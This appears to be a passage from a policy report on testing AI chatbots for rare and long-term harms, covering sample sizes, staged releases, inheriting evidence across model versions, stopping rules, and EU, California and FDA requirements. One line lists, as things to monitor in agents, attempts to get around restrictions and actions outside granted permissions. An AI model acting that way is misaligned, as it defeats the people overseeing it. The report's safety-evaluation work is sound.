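| Few people have the disease | A specialist tool has a few hundred users | A smaller test, with closer monitoring |

Checking whether a new model has reduced a predecessor's known failure can require a much larger test. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a successor had halved that rate, a developer would need about 147,000 independent replies from each model. In a general test of 3,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would be expected to produce only about one such reply.

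Vulnerable users need their own sample. If they make up 1% of all users, a random sample of 3,000 people includes about 30 vulnerable users. If nobody in the sample has a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for users as a whole but about 10% for vulnerable users. Recruiting 300 vulnerable people separately, with the supervision described earlier, would lower their limit to 1% if none of them had a failure.

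How much harm is worth accepting depends on the benefit. Suppose a product substantially helps 1 user in 10 and seriously harms 1 in 1,000, so it helps 100 people for each one it harms. A product that helps only 1 in 200 would have to harm no more than 1 in 20,000 to keep the same ratio. To show that it meets this limit, its developer would need to observe 60,000 users with no serious harm, compared with 3,000 for the first product.

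### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

AI models change much more often than drugs, whose composition normally stays the same for years. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a developer that followed 100 users for a year would have released nearly 30 more models by the time it got its result. A new release doesn't always replace the previous model, but a model can also change while keeping its name, as GPT-5 did between August and October 2025.

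This is a serious objection to a one-year trial of a single version, but not to tests of long sessions, because a developer can simulate thousands of sessions at once.

Developers can also withdraw a model from everyone within hours, while a recalled drug may stay in bathroom cabinets. But a model spreads much faster. Natalizumab took more than six years to reach about 83,000 people. A new default model in ChatGPT could reach more than that on its first day, so withdrawing it quickly helps only if somebody notices the failure quickly.

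Drug trials also rely on doctors to choose the patients and the dose. A doctor can refuse a drug to someone with a weak liver, but a person with a history of psychosis can use a chatbot all night without telling anyone. A trial that fixes use at ten minutes a day therefore covers less of a chatbot's risk than a normal-dose trial covers of a drug's.

E1's mix of many short observations and some long ones still makes sense for chatbots, but there is much less reason to use its specific numbers. ICH chose six months based on what it knew about side effects, and nobody has comparable evidence on when chatbots cause harm.

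### When a new version can inherit its predecessor's record

If every update cancelled all earlier evidence, no frequently updated product could ever build up a long record. If a developer carried everything over, it could miss a new failure. The European Code has a formal middle way, in which a developer can skip certain requirements, such as independent external evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer model". It must compare the new model with a reference model it knows well, and three conditions apply for each risk:

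- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A new flagship model will seldom qualify, because developers build it to score higher, but a smaller, cheaper version might. The third condition offers little protection against failures in long use, because a developer that has never tested either model at turn 300 won't know of any difference there. A model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the reference without a full assessment under the Code, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

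The US system for medical devices allows a similar shortcut. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A maker can also submit a plan for future changes to avoid filing a new application for each one.

For long use, what carries over depends on what changed.

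| Change | Evidence that may carry over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model in the same product | Session lengths, the number of heavy users, background rates | The model's behaviour, especially late in a session |
| Memory across sessions | Behaviour in a first session | Later sessions with the same person |
| Longer context window | Sessions that fitted the old window | Sessions that exceed it |
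| A warmer personality | Mostly results on practical tasks such as coding | Attachment and dependence over weeks |
| A more persistent agent | Short tasks that it completes easily | Impossible tasks and long runs |

A developer that carries over an upper limit on the failure rate from an older version can raise it to allow for changes in the new one. The real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was about 2.5 times as high for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2. If 10,000 people had used an old version for 30 days without a failure, its upper limit would be 0.03%, and a similar increase would raise the new version's limit to about 0.08%. One increase is a weak guide, so a developer should use the largest it has seen across many updates.

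The developer should also test the two versions side by side on the same long conversations. The serious failure may be too rare to compare, but a milder behaviour could show a change. For example, detecting an increase in flattery from 10% to 12% of replies takes about 3,800 independent replies from each version, and fewer if both versions continue the same histories. Comparing the milder behaviour works only if it and the serious failure tend to rise together, which the developer can check in its past releases.

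Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a gradual decline. If ten successive updates each increase a failure rate by 10%, the last version fails about 2.6 times as often as the original, although no single step looks alarming. Developers should therefore keep one old version as a fixed reference.

### The arguments over approval before release

The strongest calls to require approval before release concern products that treat mental illness. At a public hearing in November 2025, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen said that AI therapy tools need rigorous clinical trials, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). He argued that the FDA too often evaluates problems only after approving a product, and that before approving a model, reviewers should examine how it might change. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for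 Health Research, called for randomised trials and warned that vulnerable users may go quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that an understaffed FDA could monitor these products after release.

In *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), Allie Maloney argues for required testing rather than a regulator's approval. She notes that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children, and that companies can drop voluntary commitments. She wants Congress to require evaluations of safety for minors, with public results, and to create a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

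Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the FDA's hearing that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness products. He said that people turn to chatbots because they can't get other help, and he opposed overly prescriptive new rules. His company would benefit from avoiding such rules, but the unmet need is real. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

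Leo Celi and his colleague Hilel, of MIT, objected at the hearing to relying on a single review, because these tools change too often. They asked the FDA to require companies to give independent researchers a way to test their models continuously. Zuckerman's view that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate may be a reason to keep such products off the market, or a reason to think that approving one version would achieve little.

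Delay can also cause harm when the new version is safer. Suppose the current version harms 1 in 10,000 users a month and its replacement would harm half as many. With 100 million users, each month of delay would mean 5,000 more people harmed. Such a case is plausible, since the newest models in Transluce's tests reinforced delusions or mania much less often than the older ones. An approval system would need a fast route for such replacements, or a way to restrict the old model in the meantime.

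The case for approval is stronger for slow harms than for failures within a session. To catch those failures, a developer can test every new version on thousands of long conversations, which is more useful than approving one version once. But monitoring can't easily show that a companion or therapy product makes people more depressed over six months, because it has no comparison group. A required trial before wide release would provide one. Such trials are feasible, and Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth has run a randomised trial of its therapy chatbot, Therabot, in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved.

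### Using a staged release as a longer test

Releasing a model to a limited group can quickly provide evidence about long-duration use. If 10,000 people use the model for 30 days and none encounters a particular failure, the 30-day rate of that failure is probably below about 0.03%. A group of 10,000 is more than five times the number of people who finished the largest four-week trial described earlier.

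The real limit will usually be higher. If half of the users leave before day 30, it rises to 0.06%. If the developer also notices only one failure in five, because most of the harm happens away from the chatbot, it rises to 0.3%. A group of 10,000 may also include very few heavy users. If 1 person in 1,000 uses the model for more than four hours a day, the group has about ten heavy users, and a month with no observed failures rules out only failure rates above about 26% for them. Adding 1,000 heavy users of the previous version would lower that limit to 0.3%.

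Each stage also affects how large the next one can safely be. The table shows what happens if every stage lasts 30 days and is ten times as large as the one before.

| Users in a clean stage | Upper limit on the 30-day rate | Users in the next stage | Failures expected there if the rate is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 100,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 million | 30 |

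The last column stays the same because the limit falls as fast as the group grows. If each stage were only three times as large as the one before, the figure would be nine, but reaching a million users would take longer. Even a stage the same size as the one before could still have three failures. A staged release therefore can't replace testing for a failure that might kill someone, though it can limit how many people are harmed.

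Staggering the start can reveal a failure before most people have used the model long enough to encounter it. If a failure tends to appear in the fourth week of use and all 10,000 people start on the same day, the cases will appear at almost the same time. If 2,500 people start each week instead, the first group can reveal the problem while the last is still in its first week.

People who volunteer for early access may be keener on technology, more forgiving and less likely to be lonely than later users, and a company's own staff are even less typical. For an existing product, the developer can instead give the new version to a random sample of its users and keep a second random sample on the old one. Any difference between the two groups is then probably due to the new version. This design can't show whether both versions are worse than using no chatbot, and it excludes people who stopped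 using the product because of earlier versions.

Before anyone depends on a model, it can be tested in a shadow deployment, where it receives real requests but nobody acts on its answers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists this among the methods the FDA is considering for medical devices. Shadow deployment is useful for checking single replies, but it can't show how a user would have reacted over 300 turns.

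During a staged release, the developer should keep a record for each person as well as each conversation. Otherwise, 40 mildly worrying conversations with one user look the same as one such conversation with each of 40 people. Useful measures include:

- total hours, active days and the longest session
- whether use is growing, especially late at night
- the turn number and date of every flagged reply
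- answers to short surveys on mood, sleep and contact with other people
- why people stopped, and how they were a month later.

For agents, the equivalents are the length of each run, attempts to get around a restriction, actions outside the agent's permissions, and how often people had to step in. This amount of monitoring intrudes on privacy, so users should know about it and be able to decline. Those who decline may differ from those who accept, so the developer should report how many declined.

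Before the release, the developer also needs to write rules for when to stop it. One clear case of a model encouraging suicide is enough to pause access and investigate. A harm that also occurs without the model needs a threshold. Suppose 1 in 1,000 comparable people has a psychiatric emergency in any 30 days, so a group of 10,000 would have about ten. A developer could pause if the count reaches 16. The chance of a pause is about 5% if the model does no harm and 84% if it doubles the risk. Checking the count every day doesn't cause extra false alarms, because the count can only rise and the threshold stays the same.

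A stage should end when enough people have reached the relevant amount of use, rather than on a set date. If the developer replaces the model on day 15 of a 30-day stage, nobody in the group will have used either version for 30 days, so a month without problems is evidence about the product rather than about one model. A developer must also be able to withdraw access quickly, as OpenAI did with its long-running research model.

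### What current rules require

Neither the European Code nor California's companion-chatbot law sets a minimum number of users or a minimum length of use for a safety test, and the FDA has not proposed either minimum for generative mental-health devices.

The Code is voluntary, as CSET notes, and its safety chapter covers only general-purpose models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must run tests that match how people are expected to use the model, and give its evaluation teams enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs". The Code also lists large-scale manipulation, particularly through multi-turn conversations, as a risk to assess. A developer could reasonably conclude that it has to test long sessions, but the Code doesn't define "long".

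The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. This gives evaluators time to design the tests, run them and analyse the results, and doesn't require anyone to use the model for 20 days. The developer must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help readers interpret the results but can't establish a failure rate.

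The rules after release are more specific. Signatories must monitor their models, and the Code lists gradually expanding access as one possible safeguard. They must report a death to the EU's AI Office within ten days of learning that a model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. If a planned change undermines the original case for a model's safety, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

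California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. It requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, but not to test a chatbot before release. Its only figure for length of use is in a rule that chatbots must, by default, remind users the operator knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening for six months might never receive that reminder.

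From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law limits these reports to that count and descriptions of the operator's procedures, so they won't include the number of users or hours of use. If one operator reports 1,000 referrals and another 10,000, readers won't be able to tell which had the higher rate.

In its paper for the November 2025 meeting, the FDA said that the right length for a study depends on factors including the device, the course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment. A trial for chronic depression would presumably have to last longer than one for occasional cravings. The FDA asked its advisers how long follow-up should be but did not propose a figure.

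In a second paper, published in August 2026, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Lenz. Lenz adds that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in practice. The FDA also uses the paper to ask for advice on sample sizes. The agency says on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. More than 500 comments with competing advice had come in by the time of RAPS's *GenAI*.

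Any future FDA standard would cover only products that legally count as medical devices. MedTech Dive reported after the August paper that no such device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review. A general assistant or companion chatbot may also fall outside the FDA's rules, even if people talk to it for hours every day.
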